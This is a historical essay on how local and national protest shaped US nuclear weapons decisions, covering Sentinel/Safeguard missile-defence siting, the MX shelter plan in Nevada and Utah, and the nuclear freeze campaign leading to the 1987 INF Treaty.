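Defence secretary Robert McNamara had resisted a missile-defence system for years, because the Soviet Union could overwhelm it cheaply with extra warheads. But the Joint Chiefs and powerful members of Congress wanted one, and President Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him of leaving a gap in the country's defences. On 18 September 1967 McNamara announced a "thin" system against the few missiles that China might have in the 1970s. The physicist Richard Garwin called it "anti-Republican" rather than anti-Chinese, according to *ABM Deployment*, a history of the programme.

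Until then the critics had mostly argued inside the government. *Advice and Dissent*, a 1970s book about scientists in public controversies, describes how Hans Bethe and other former advisers turned to Congress and the public after Johnson overruled them. They had a hard task, since two out of three Americans in a survey a few years earlier had thought the country already had a missile defence.

People paid attention when the Army began choosing sites. It planned sites at 17 locations, including Boston, Chicago, Detroit, Seattle, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Sentinel-Safeguard* (1973). In September 1968 Representative Thomas Pelly complained that the Army intended to build within a mile of Seattle after promising not to. Around Chicago, engineers drilled test holes at five possible sites, one of them inside the village of Westchester.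 A physicist at the nearby Argonne National Laboratory noticed and told the newspapers, according to Selk's *Sentinel in the Backyard* (1969).

Five scientists then formed the West Suburban Concerned Scientists Group. They warned that the site would make Chicago a target for Soviet missiles, and that a warhead might explode by accident or too early when the Army fired it. Residents could understand both dangers without following the debate over nuclear strategy. Physicists were also harder than other protesters to dismiss as cranks.

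Sentinel was meant to protect the same people who objected to it. Time's *The ABM* explained that the Army wanted sites near cities so that it could add Sprint missiles later. Moving the sites would calm the opposition but deprive the cities of this second line of defence, which many residents evidently preferred to go without.

Boston was the first city scheduled for construction. By January 1969 contractors were clearing ground for a radar at Sharpner's Pond, 22 miles north of the city, and the Army was preparing a second radar and launch site at Reading. *Today in Space and Missile Defense History* (Lang, 2015) reports that officials found no organised opposition in Reading earlier that month. On 29 January the Army held a public meeting at the town's high school. About 1,800 people came through a snowstorm, many of them from other towns and states. Opponents arrived two hours early to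 set out leaflets and petitions. An Army general and his colleagues spent three hours discussing construction, utilities, housing and schools, while the audience heckled them and asked about accidental explosions.

The crowd was therefore partly a regional movement that had found a good local venue. Three former advisers to President Kennedy then urged his brother, Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, to join the opposition. Senator Kennedy wrote to the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, on 31 January, and on 6 February Laird stopped all land purchases and construction.

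### Why Nixon moved the sites

Laird's order came eight days after the Reading meeting and 15 months after the Defense Department had published its first list of sites. The meeting cannot have been the only cause, because President Nixon's administration had begun reviewing strategic weapons on 20 January, the day he took office. But *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) reports that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said the halt was meant "to pull the teeth of public criticism". Kissinger wanted to keep the programme, so his admission is strong evidence that protest caused the pause.

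Officials also had strategic reasons, unrelated to suburban protest, to move away from defending cities. The State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* record David Packard, Laird's deputy, saying on 19 February that the Soviets could defeat a defence of cities at low cost. Another official warned that protecting the population would look like preparation for a first strike. Packard preferred to protect the Minuteman missiles, which the United States kept in underground silos. Even an imperfect defence of them would be useful, because an attacker could not be sure of destroying all the missiles.

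It was not very secure, however. Kissinger (1969), in *Modified Sentinel System*, told Nixon on 5 March that no member of the Joint Chiefs wanted to install a significant Minuteman defence yet. He added that moving radars more than about 50 miles from the cities would make the system much harder to expand later, and that some of the Chiefs would probably oppose the move. He expected critics to see the relocation as an attempt to reduce public criticism. At a meeting the same day, Packard said there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead" (National Security Council, 1969).

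Politics explains the new locations better than cost does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the redesigned system would cost $8.7 billion through 1976, compared with $8.8 billion for Sentinel. On 10 March, an aide warned Nixon that Johnson's version had no chance in the Senate. Most likely, the protests made suburban sites unacceptable, and the strategic argument gave Nixon somewhere else to put the interceptors.

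On 14 March he announced the new system, Safeguard. It would have up to 12 sites, starting beside Minuteman fields at Malmstrom in Montana and Grand Forks in North Dakota. Spinardi considers it only slightly different from Sentinel technically. At Sharpner's Pond, the excavation for the radar filled with water and became the centre of a park, according to *Sharpner's Pond Sentinel ABM Site*.

### From twelve sites to one

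The suburbs had got what they wanted, but opposition in the Senate continued to grow. *When Outsiders Can Be Effective*, a later chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, explains that the issue of "bombs in the backyard" had made the programme visible, and that Congress then re-examined all of it. Many senators were already angry about Vietnam and the rising cost of weapons, and the local campaigns gave them a reason to look closely at this programme.

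National opinion put much less pressure on senators. In April 1969, 47% of Americans favoured deployment, 26% opposed it and the rest were undecided. In July, Gallup found only 23% in favour, but 58% were uninformed or undecided. In another poll, 84% thought the country should have some missile defence. None of these polls shows a majority for cancellation. Senators heard from organised opponents and sceptical scientists, but most voters had no firm view.

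On 6 August, the Senate voted on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, to cut off all money for Safeguard while allowing research on other missile defences. The vote tied at 50–50, which was enough to defeat the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew then added his vote to make it 50–51. A second amendment, which would have stopped deployment but paid for research on Safeguard, lost by 49 to 51, with Smith voting against it. One more senator on Smith's side would have carried the first amendment, but the House later approved Safeguard by about three to one and might not have accepted a ban. A year later, an attempt to remove money for additional sites failed by 47 to 52, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*.

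The administration did not tell the public that its own experts had doubts about Safeguard. Spinardi found an Army estimate that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned that Safeguard would work as specified but do very little for its military purposes. Each site relied on a single large radar, which an attacker could destroy first. Spinardi finds the government's approval of Safeguard harder to explain than its later decision to close it.

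One answer is that Nixon wanted something to trade in the talks with the Soviet Union on limiting strategic weapons, which began in November 1969. The Soviet negotiators were eager to discuss missile defence. In April 1971 Nixon told Republican senators that the talks would have no chance if the Senate gave away what he hoped to bargain with. But Congress had weakened his position, since few of the senators who had supported Safeguard in 1969 still wanted all 12 sites.

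The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a missile field. The Senate approved it 88 to 2. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site, and the United States kept Grand Forks. The Army declared it fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down, and the Army withdrew it from service in February 1976, after the country had spent more than $30 billion (in 2010 dollars).

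By then no suburb was fighting Safeguard. The treaty had limited its size, and the technical weaknesses that officials had discussed privately since 1969 left little reason to run it. Residents had helped start the argument, but they did not decide its outcome.

### The MX in the desert

By the late 1970s, American planners feared that more accurate Soviet warheads could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. In 1979 President Carter approved the MX, a larger, mobile missile that would carry ten warheads. The Air Force planned to shuttle 200 of them among 4,600 concrete shelters, giving each missile 23 possible positions about a mile apart. Unless the Soviets knew which shelters were occupied, they would have to attack all 4,600 to be sure of destroying the 200 missiles.

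The plan therefore needed a great deal of land. The Department of Energy put the deployment area at about 42,000 square miles of Nevada and Utah, though the installations would have occupied only part of it. The Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper, told readers in *How the MX missile fits into the U.S. defense strategy* (1980) to expect 12,000 miles of new road and two major air bases. The system might have used 100 billion gallons of water over its lifetime, which History News Network describes as almost six years' supply for Las Vegas.

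Some local politicians welcomed the jobs at first. Residents of Beaver County, Utah, weighed the money against the arrival of 12,000 to 105,000 construction workers and the effects on their land and water, according to Utah History to Go's *The MX Missile Project*. They also had to consider that the shelters were meant to draw Soviet warheads. Utah Humanities' *Citizen Activists Derail MX Missile System* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs telling residents, "We're sorry that someone has to be the bull's-eye, but you're it!"

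The first opponents included groups that seldom worked together. Ranchers in the Sagebrush Rebellion, a movement against federal control of western land, feared losing their grazing and water. Western Shoshone and Paiute activists, many of them ranchers too, were already campaigning for their treaty rights. The Western Shoshone held that an 1863 treaty had not given up their land. An article from the American Historical Association traces this "unlikely alliance" to a shared concern for the land. Miners, environmentalists, academics and state officials joined some of the same ranchers in the Great Basin MX Alliance. Activists quoted by High Country News still treat that group as a model.

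The Mormon Church, to which about two-thirds of Utah's people belonged, was the plan's most powerful opponent and the last to speak. On 5 May 1981 its three leaders issued a statement warning that the plan might invite a first strike, spread fallout over much of the country and strain the region's water and communities. They also condemned the arms race in general, and called it ironic that a weapon able to destroy much of civilisation should be based where their ancestors had settled to spread a gospel of peace. The *New York Times* accused the Church of using national morality to serve "an obviously parochial interest". The criticism was partly fair, but that local interest also made the statement hard for politicians to dismiss. Utah's governor, Scott Matheson, told Time that it would be "pretty tough for the President to ignore" (*Mormon leaders protest*).

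Today in Mormon History's *40 years ago today* (2021) reports that both of Utah's senators, Orrin Hatch and Jake Garn, immediately switched from supporting the plan to fighting it. Garn's change was probably less sudden than this suggests, because in 1980 he and Paul Laxalt of Nevada had already asked for a Senate hearing at which critics could challenge the Air Force's plan.

### Reagan cancels the shelters

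President Reagan cancelled the shelters on 2 October 1981, about two years after the Air Force announced them and five months after the Church's statement. He kept the missile and said he would put a limited number in existing silos.

Reagan gave a technical explanation, saying that the Soviets could build missiles as cheaply as the United States could build shelters, and faster, according to the transcript from the Reagan Library (1981). When a reporter asked whether he was giving in to the Mormon Church and to Laxalt, a close friend, Reagan said no and cited an expert panel that had studied the options. He said no again when asked a second time about Laxalt.

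His denial is weak evidence, but no known private admission like Kissinger's contradicts it. The technical objection to the shelters was also serious. But Reagan had just called them as vulnerable as the existing silos, and he then chose the silos. When reporters pointed this out, he said that strengthening the silos would buy time. His argument was a good reason not to spend an estimated $34 billion to $56 billion on shelters, but it didn't show that the missile would be safe in the silos. Local opposition very likely made the cheaper choice more attractive, though the evidence for this is weaker than for Sentinel.

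One opponent recalled in a WGBH interview that moral objections mattered most in defeating the MX. He had at first opposed only the shelters but came to oppose the missile itself. Many activists may have changed their views in the same way, but the government abandoned the shelters and kept the missile.

Congress cut the number of MX missiles after ranchers in Nevada and Utah had won their fight against basing them there. In December 1982 it refused to pay for Reagan's next plan, a tightly packed group of new silos in Wyoming. It then allowed production of missiles for existing silos, but in 1985 it capped deployment there at 50 until the administration found a less vulnerable way to base them. The first went on alert in Wyoming in 1986. Members of Congress had doubts about the silos and about the missile's effect on arms talks, and many had also heard from the national campaign for a nuclear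 freeze.

### Why sites produce opposition

Opponents of the two systems had most success in changing the location:

| Outcome | Sentinel and Safeguard | MX |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Moved from suburbs to missile fields, largely because of local protest | Moved from desert shelters to existing silos, probably with help from local protest |
| Number | From 17 planned locations to one, mainly because of Congress and the treaty | From 200 missiles to 50, mainly because of Congress and doubts about basing |
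| Weapon | Built, then closed within months | Built and deployed |

The dangers of a nuclear strategy fall on the whole country, so few individuals have much reason to fight it. A missile site concentrates the harm on people who can name what they will lose, such as a well, a grazing permit or the value of a house. They often already share a church or a town council, and they share a representative in Congress who needs their votes. The historian William Appleman Williams advised the American left to learn from the Mormon statement. He admired the church leaders' grasp of the power of "organizing a relatively small number of people in a specific region", according to Today in Mormon History.

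Local costs do not always lead to public opposition. By the end of 1963 the Air Force had placed 150 Minuteman missiles across 13,500 square miles of South Dakota, and the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle* says they went largely unnoticed. These silos also made the people living nearby a target, but they were small and underground, and they were installed before Vietnam had made people suspicious of the Pentagon. In Chicago and Boston, by contrast, scientists explained the danger to residents and a senator took up their complaint. In Utah, the Church backed the opponents, and the state's politicians could not ignore it.

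Siting a missile system gives residents influence because the government needs something from them, as a company does when it wants to build a data centre. They lose that influence once the government no longer needs it. Safeguard went to North Dakota, where several hundred people in Fargo came to hear speakers attack it, but others wanted the construction money. The Air Force put the 50 MX missiles in silos it already had, so it no longer needed the ranchers' land.

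## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1980–1987

The nuclear freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop building nuclear weapons altogether, a broader goal than that of the ranchers and churches of Nevada and Utah, who in the same years opposed one missile in their own region. The campaign could start without a leak because Presidents Carter and Reagan had announced their new weapons openly. In most polls, more than 70% of Americans liked the idea of a freeze, and in June 1982 the campaign drew the largest political demonstration the country had seen.

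The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, and the movement had faded by the end of 1984. But in December 1987 Reagan, who had fought the campaign for years, signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. Historians still argue over how much the protesters contributed to the treaty.

### A proposal that voters could understand

The campaign began with Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had worked at a peace institute in Stockholm. In April 1980 she published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop the "testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Each side would keep what it had, and reductions could follow. According to Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, the reasoning was that the two countries could already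 destroy each other many times over, and that more weapons, especially ones aimed at the other side's forces, would make nuclear war more likely.

Earlier arms control had been hard for outsiders to judge. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never voted on, set a ceiling of 2,250 launchers for each side and lower limits for particular kinds of missile. People could understand a halt without following such numbers. The proposal was short enough to print on a ballot, and a town meeting could debate it in an evening.

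Forsberg also deliberately kept the proposal moderate. A Quaker organisation had called for a freeze by the United States alone, and another group wanted to suspend nuclear power as well. She left out both demands because she thought no disarmament campaign could succeed without middle-class, middle-of-the-road citizens. Unlike the test-ban protesters whom Graham criticises, she built her campaign around a mutual agreement.

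The hard part was checking that the Soviets complied. Forsberg believed a freeze would be easier to verify than the SALT agreements, using existing methods such as satellites. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, agreed only in part. Satellites could detect new missiles being deployed and full test flights, but not work inside factories or component tests. The SALT negotiators had counted launchers because launchers are visible. A ban on production would probably require inspectors on Soviet soil, the demand that had blocked a full test ban.

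### From town meetings to Central Park

Randall Kehler, a war resister who had served 22 months in prison, organised the first votes. In November 1980, 59% of voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a mutual freeze, according to Wallis's *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities in those districts that chose Reagan for president.

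Reagan's first year in office probably helped the campaign more than its organisers could. In October 1981 he said that a limited nuclear war was possible, apparently meaning one confined to Europe, and he had opened no talks on long-range weapons. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, also stresses that Reagan planned to raise defence spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion by 1986 while cutting 83 social programmes. Unemployment climbed to 10.8% by the end of 1982, and people who had never joined a peace group could object to paying for missiles in a recession.

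In March 1982, 157 town meetings in Vermont voted for a freeze. Wallis, who runs a disarmament group, counts 446 town meetings and 276 city councils across the country voting for one by September. He also counts 11 state legislatures, but Lowenthal and Freedman found only seven in December, so these totals are approximate. In April 1982, people in 650 communities attended talks, films and vigils about nuclear war during Ground Zero Week.

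On 12 June nearly a million people gathered in New York's Central Park, during a United Nations session on disarmament. Forsberg told them, "Until the arms race stops, we will not go home and be quiet." Reagan, who had returned from Europe the day before, spent the evening at Camp David. Peterson found that he complained in his diary about the film he watched that night and did not mention the rally, though his staff were paying much closer attention.

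### What the polls measured

The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) and Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reported polls that tested how firm support for a freeze was. These polls, along with two that Santese and Peterson cite, show that large majorities supported a freeze by both sides, while small minorities supported one that might leave the United States behind.

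| Poll | What it asked about | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, June 1981 | An agreement with the Soviet Union "not to build any more nuclear weapons in the future" | 72% |
| NBC News/Associated Press, April 1982 | A freeze by both countries | 74% |
| *New York Times*/CBS, 1982 | A freeze on both arsenals at present levels | 72% |
| *New York Times*/CBS, 1982 | A freeze that would allow the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength | 30% |
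| Gallup, May 1983 | An agreement for "an immediate, verifiable freeze" on testing, production and deployment | 60% of evangelicals, 75% of others |
| Gallup, May 1983 | A freeze by the United States alone | 22% |

Evangelicals made up 17% of Gallup's May 1983 sample, so about 72% of all respondents wanted a verifiable freeze. About three-quarters thought the Soviets would not let inspectors examine their weapons. At least 48% must therefore have favoured a freeze that they expected the Soviets to block by refusing inspections. A Gallup consultant thought that people treated the freeze question as hypothetical, which would explain why more of the same respondents approved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms (43%) than disapproved (34%).

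On Graham's scale, support above 70% should have deterred Reagan from fighting back, but it did not. This may be because, judging by the polls, support would be closer to 30% if he could convince Americans that the Soviets were ahead or would cheat. He could do that without making them dislike the idea of a freeze.

### Votes without binding force

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, a month after Representative Edward Markey had done so in the House. A rival resolution proposed a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. Reagan endorsed this version, which let him support a freeze in name while continuing his weapons programme.

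The House chose between the two ideas on 5 August. William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered reductions to equal levels as a substitute for an immediate freeze, and Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590* records that the substitute passed by 204 to 202. If one member had switched sides, it would have failed on a tie.

Wisconsin voted on the freeze that September, and nine more states voted in November. It passed in all ten states except Arizona. By the campaign's own count, which includes the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties, 11.6 million people voted yes and 7.9 million no. The ballot wording sometimes helped. New Jersey's question, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, also included spending the savings on "human needs and tax reduction".

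The campaign's hardest fight was in California. Supporters collected more than 750,000 signatures and spent about $2 million on advertising. In one commercial, Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon stood in gasoline and compared their stocks of matches. In another, Charlton Heston replied that the Soviets would not honour a freeze and that nobody could verify one. Voters heard the case against the measure for months before passing it by 52% to 48%, a much smaller margin than the national polls would suggest.

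A week before the election, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* reported that the economy was the most discussed issue but that the freeze was also prominent. Peterson counts 26 defeated members who had been inclined to support the president. Most of them probably lost their seats because of the recession. Still, the new House was much more supportive, and on 4 May 1983 it passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*.

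By then members had added so many conditions to the resolution that both sides claimed to have won. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* describes more than 40 hours of debate over seven weeks. The final text asked negotiators to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that, under a late amendment, the freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time. Illinois Issues (1983) judged that the result neither endorsed Reagan's policy nor fully repudiated it. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called the resolution "greatly improved" but still refused to support it.

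The House resolution would not have bound Reagan, and on 31 October the Senate defeated a freeze by 18 votes. Many representatives had wanted to please voters without cancelling any weapons. On 24 May, 20 days after voting for the freeze, the House backed a commission that had recommended building the MX missile.

### The White House counter-campaign

Through 1981, Reagan's staff worried more about protests in Europe than at home, and American newspapers treated the freeze as a minor movement. The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution changed their minds. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. He wanted to keep activists from learning how closely the White House was watching them.

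Red Cavaney, who worked on the president's relations with outside groups, advised on 16 April that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise the movement completely. He thought officials should avoid mocking people whose beliefs might have moral roots, and should slow the movement's momentum through the press. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration should adopt the word "freeze" because it could not win over any significant part of the movement without it.

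Clark set up an interagency body, the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group, to persuade anxious Americans that Reagan's policies would best reduce the danger of war. Robert McFarlane, Clark's deputy, later described its methods to the historian Lawrence Wittner, who quotes him in the Boston Review. McFarlane told officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to each make at least four appearances within 30 days. In each city they were to speak at a college, to a civic group, on drive-time radio and on another talk show. The effort lasted about a year. Officials also lobbied Congress, and in Wisconsin they pressed the governor and other candidates to oppose the referendum.

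Religious voters worried the White House most. The Catholic bishops were drafting a letter on nuclear war. The final version, in 1983, supported "immediate, bilateral verifiable agreements" to halt new weapons, though it endorsed no particular political campaign. Republicans lost 7% of the Catholic vote in 1982, and an unsigned memorandum that December recommended dividing the bishops by raising abortion. Cavaney hoped to use evangelicals as a counterweight and assumed that "virtually all" of them would support the president. He badly misjudged them, as Gallup found that 60% of evangelicals favored a verifiable freeze. In March 1983, Reagan argued against the freeze at the evangelicals' national convention, in the speech where he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

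Reagan also suggested that Moscow was behind the movement. At a press conference in November 1982, he said most supporters were sincere but that there was "no question about foreign agents" who had helped to instigate the big demonstrations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal* printed Forsberg's answer. She said his main source seemed to be a *Reader's Digest* article that linked the campaign's founding conference in March 1981 to a speech by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, a month earlier. But her proposal was already almost a year old by then, she said, and the two Soviet visitors who spoke openly at the conference were unenthusiastic about a freeze.

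An FBI report declassified in March 1983 found that the Soviets did not "directly control or manipulate" the campaign. They did try to benefit from it, and the Soviet Novosti Press Agency published a pamphlet, *Arms Freeze* (1984), urging Washington to accept a freeze.

In a December 1982 poll for Time, 39% of registered voters agreed that foreign communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, which is evidence against Peterson's view that Reagan's accusation had little effect. The share who saw a genuine grass-roots drive fell from 38% in June to 32%. Over two months, the share who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons fell from 71% to 59%. No poll can separate the effect of Reagan's accusation from that of the rest of the government's campaign, but opinion was moving toward his position within weeks of the referendums.

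### New words and a new offer

The administration also changed what it said about nuclear war. On 17 April 1982 Reagan declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters he was with them. On 9 May, at Eureka College in Illinois, he made his first offer on long-range weapons, under which each side would cut its ballistic missile warheads by at least a third, to equal levels, and keep no more than half of the remainder on land.

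Santese traces the Eureka speech to the recommendations of Clark's group. She argues that the freeze campaign, Congress and the allies forced Reagan to make an offer before he had finished the build-up he considered necessary for negotiating. The timing supports her argument. Reagan had been president for almost 16 months without making such an offer, and he gave the speech two months after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution. The officials' memoranda also date from that spring.

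The movement had less influence on the terms of the offer. The Soviet Union kept a larger share of its nuclear force on land than the United States did, so the offer would have required the largest concessions where the Soviets were strongest. Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who writes that most observers saw such proposals as attempts to stall arms control. Some conservatives still thought Reagan had given too much away. Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative campaign group, complained in July 1982 that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

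### The zero option

Reagan had made his most important nuclear proposal six months before the Eureka speech, in response to public opposition in Western Europe. In December 1979 the NATO allies had decided to station 572 American intermediate-range missiles there, a mix of cruise missiles and Pershing IIs, starting in late 1983. They also promised to negotiate with Moscow, which was already deploying its own new missile, the SS-20. By 1981 huge crowds were demonstrating against the plan in nearly every West European country, and several social-democratic parties supported the demonstrators.

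On 18 November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union removed all of its intermediate-range missiles, an offer known as the zero option. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* shows that several officials expected and wanted the Soviets to refuse. Moscow would have had to give up about 1,100 missiles in exchange for the cancellation of American missiles that did not yet exist. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised the offer, disliked most arms control. His superior, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, hesitated at first because he feared that the Soviets might accept. Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that the offer was not negotiable and would look like "a frivolous propaganda exercise".

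An official at the government's arms control agency later called the offer a "formula for stalemate". Others in the administration said it was sincere, but both sides agreed that the protests had prompted it. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands of people were in the streets. He gave the speech at an hour that suited European audiences. That evening Richard Burt of the State Department told Mary Kaldor, a leading European activist, that the idea had come from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

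The freeze campaign deserves little credit for this offer, because the White House had not yet begun to take the campaign seriously. Knopf's foreign route fits better, though here the pressure came from allied governments that feared their own voters.

The protesters did not get what they wanted at first. In July 1982 Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, privately worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart that would have allowed some missiles on each side, but the Reagan administration insisted on zero. By March 1983 the new secretary of state, George Shultz, had persuaded Reagan to offer equal numbers instead. The Soviets refused that too, and the first American missiles arrived late that year. No European government had fallen over the missiles, though the Dutch put off their decision on deployment until 1985.

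### A shield against missiles

On 16 March 1983 the House opened its second debate on the freeze. A week later Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a system that would shoot down incoming missiles. In the speech, which surprised some of his own staff, he asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and spoke of eventually eliminating them.

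Reagan's allies had already seen missile defence as a possible answer to the campaign. In July 1982 Edward Teller wrote to Reagan that it would be "a uniquely effective reply" to the people demanding a freeze. An analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, predicted that a missile shield would turn the movement "inside out". Frances FitzGerald, a historian whom Santese discusses, regards SDI as mainly a rhetorical device for dealing with the freeze, a coming vote on the MX missile and Reagan's falling popularity.

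These letters and articles show what supporters hoped for, but do not prove that Reagan acted for the same reason. He disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, and a shield would have appealed to him even without the protests. The movement better explains the timing and language of the speech than his interest in a shield. Two weeks earlier, he had attacked the freeze in a speech to evangelicals. Now he promised something more attractive, since SDI was meant to make both arsenals harmless, while a freeze would leave them in place.

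Activists found SDI hard to fight. Freeze leaders warned that it would start an arms race in space and break the 1972 treaty on missile defence, but they organised no public events against it. Sentinel had brought drilling crews to the suburbs, but SDI was still only research, so people had no site to object to, and experts and politicians did most of the arguing. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters turned to SDI.

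Other events hurt the campaign. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which made a bargain with Moscow harder to defend. The campaign also tied itself to the Democrats. Its supporters raised about $6 million for the 1984 elections and supplied 25,000 volunteers. The party's presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed a freeze but won only one state. Donations, petitions and press coverage then dried up, and the campaign merged with SANE, the old test-ban group.

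### Explaining Reagan's turn

In January 1984, ten months before the election, Reagan said that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in avoiding war and reducing arms. He met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985, and the two discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik the next year. Reagan's position had changed since he entered office with 31 fellow members of a group that had led the fight against Carter's arms control efforts.

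Wittner and Maar think public pressure was decisive. Wittner has testimony from people who had no sympathy for the protesters. McFarlane told him that the administration needed "an arms control policy worthy of the name" to get money from Congress for its weapons. Shultz recalled that Europeans would accept the missiles only if they saw honest negotiations. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted the re-election plan, called the fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" for the president. In the summer of 1984, he and his colleagues thought Mondale was close enough to win.

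This evidence is strong for Reagan's first term. Officials admitted acting under pressure, and Maar's documents from the time confirm that they were worried. But the documents are mostly about how to defeat the freeze, and officials' worry doesn't show that they agreed to the movement's demands. Most of Wittner's testimony also comes from interviews and memoirs. Shultz wanted negotiations anyway, and public opinion was a useful argument against the Pentagon.

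Peterson argues that Wittner gives the movement too much credit. He finds that the White House treated the freeze as a threat to Reagan's re-election rather than a reason to reconsider its foreign policy, and that the movement had no influence in his second term. The second claim is too strong if Shultz's memoirs are right. After the 1984 election, Shultz warned Reagan that without meaningful negotiations Congress would not pay for key weapons and allied support would suffer. Legislators and allied governments could still apply pressure that protesters had helped to create, though by 1985 no mass campaign was left to renew it.

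Several recent biographers give most of the credit to Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Paul Lettow describes a long quest to abolish them, and Peterson notes that in 1945 Reagan had belonged to a group with the same goal. The best evidence is that he repeatedly overruled his own officials. He gave the January 1984 speech over their objections. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Reagan welcomed the idea, and Shultz had to tell unhappy subordinates that the president disagreed with them.

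Reagan had held these views for decades, so they cannot by themselves explain why he acted on them in 1984 and not in 1981. His admirers answer that he always meant to rebuild American strength before negotiating. The order of events fits that plan as well as it fits Wittner's account. Reagan's diary doesn't settle the matter either. Nearly 100 million people saw *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan wrote that it left him "greatly depressed", and then resolved to do everything possible "to have a deterrent".

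George Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, credited the military build-up. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," he said in 1992. Gorbachev and two senior colleagues denied that American strength had intimidated them, though they had their own reasons to say so. Wittner adds that the build-up partly failed, because Congress paid for only a fraction of the MX missiles. Shultz said this shortfall made limits on Soviet missiles more attractive. Bush's argument is much more convincing for the American missiles in Europe. If protesters had kept those missiles out in 1983, the United States would have had far less to trade for the Soviet SS-20s.

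Economic explanations have less support. Some writers believe Reagan designed SDI to bankrupt the Soviet Union, but FitzGerald disputes this. Wallis notes that American nuclear policy did not change at the height of the protests, and he attributes the later change partly to the boycotts that followed. More than 100 towns and cities had declared themselves nuclear-free by the end of 1985, and some refused contracts to companies that made nuclear weapons. He thinks Reagan signed the 1987 treaty partly to protect these companies. But he concedes he has no direct evidence that the boycotts affected the industry, and Morton Thiokol, the target of one boycott, said it had noticed no effect.

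### The treaty of 1987

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had refused to sign anything on intermediate-range missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. In February 1987 he dropped that condition. Notes from a meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, record him telling colleagues that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Wittner also says that Gorbachev was following the advice of antinuclear activists. The Politburo remark is good evidence because he made it in private. But he was explaining a choice he wanted to make, and Soviet voters could not have forced it on him.

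Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,752 missiles and the United States 859. It did not stop either country from testing or producing other nuclear weapons, so it met almost none of Forsberg's original demand. But it eliminated missiles that a freeze would have left in place.

European protesters probably influenced the terms of the INF Treaty. Without them, the Reagan administration might not have made an early offer, and the State Department had preferred a plan that let each side keep up to 100 launchers. The protests were not the only reason for the zero option, since Reagan also liked it for being simple and meaning real reductions. They explain very little about the treaty's timing, because the United States had offered the zero option in some form since 1981 and the Soviet position changed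 in 1987. The American freeze campaign contributed less directly, by helping to make arms talks a condition of funding new weapons.

Public pressure also made it hard for Washington to back out of the zero option. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had accepted the proposal in the hope that the Soviets would never agree to it. The West German government disliked it too, and Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, accused Reagan of forcing it on the allies. But the administration had spent years telling anxious Europeans that it would gladly give up the missiles, and Shultz thought going back on this would be "political dynamite".

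## Surveillance after Snowden, 2013–2026

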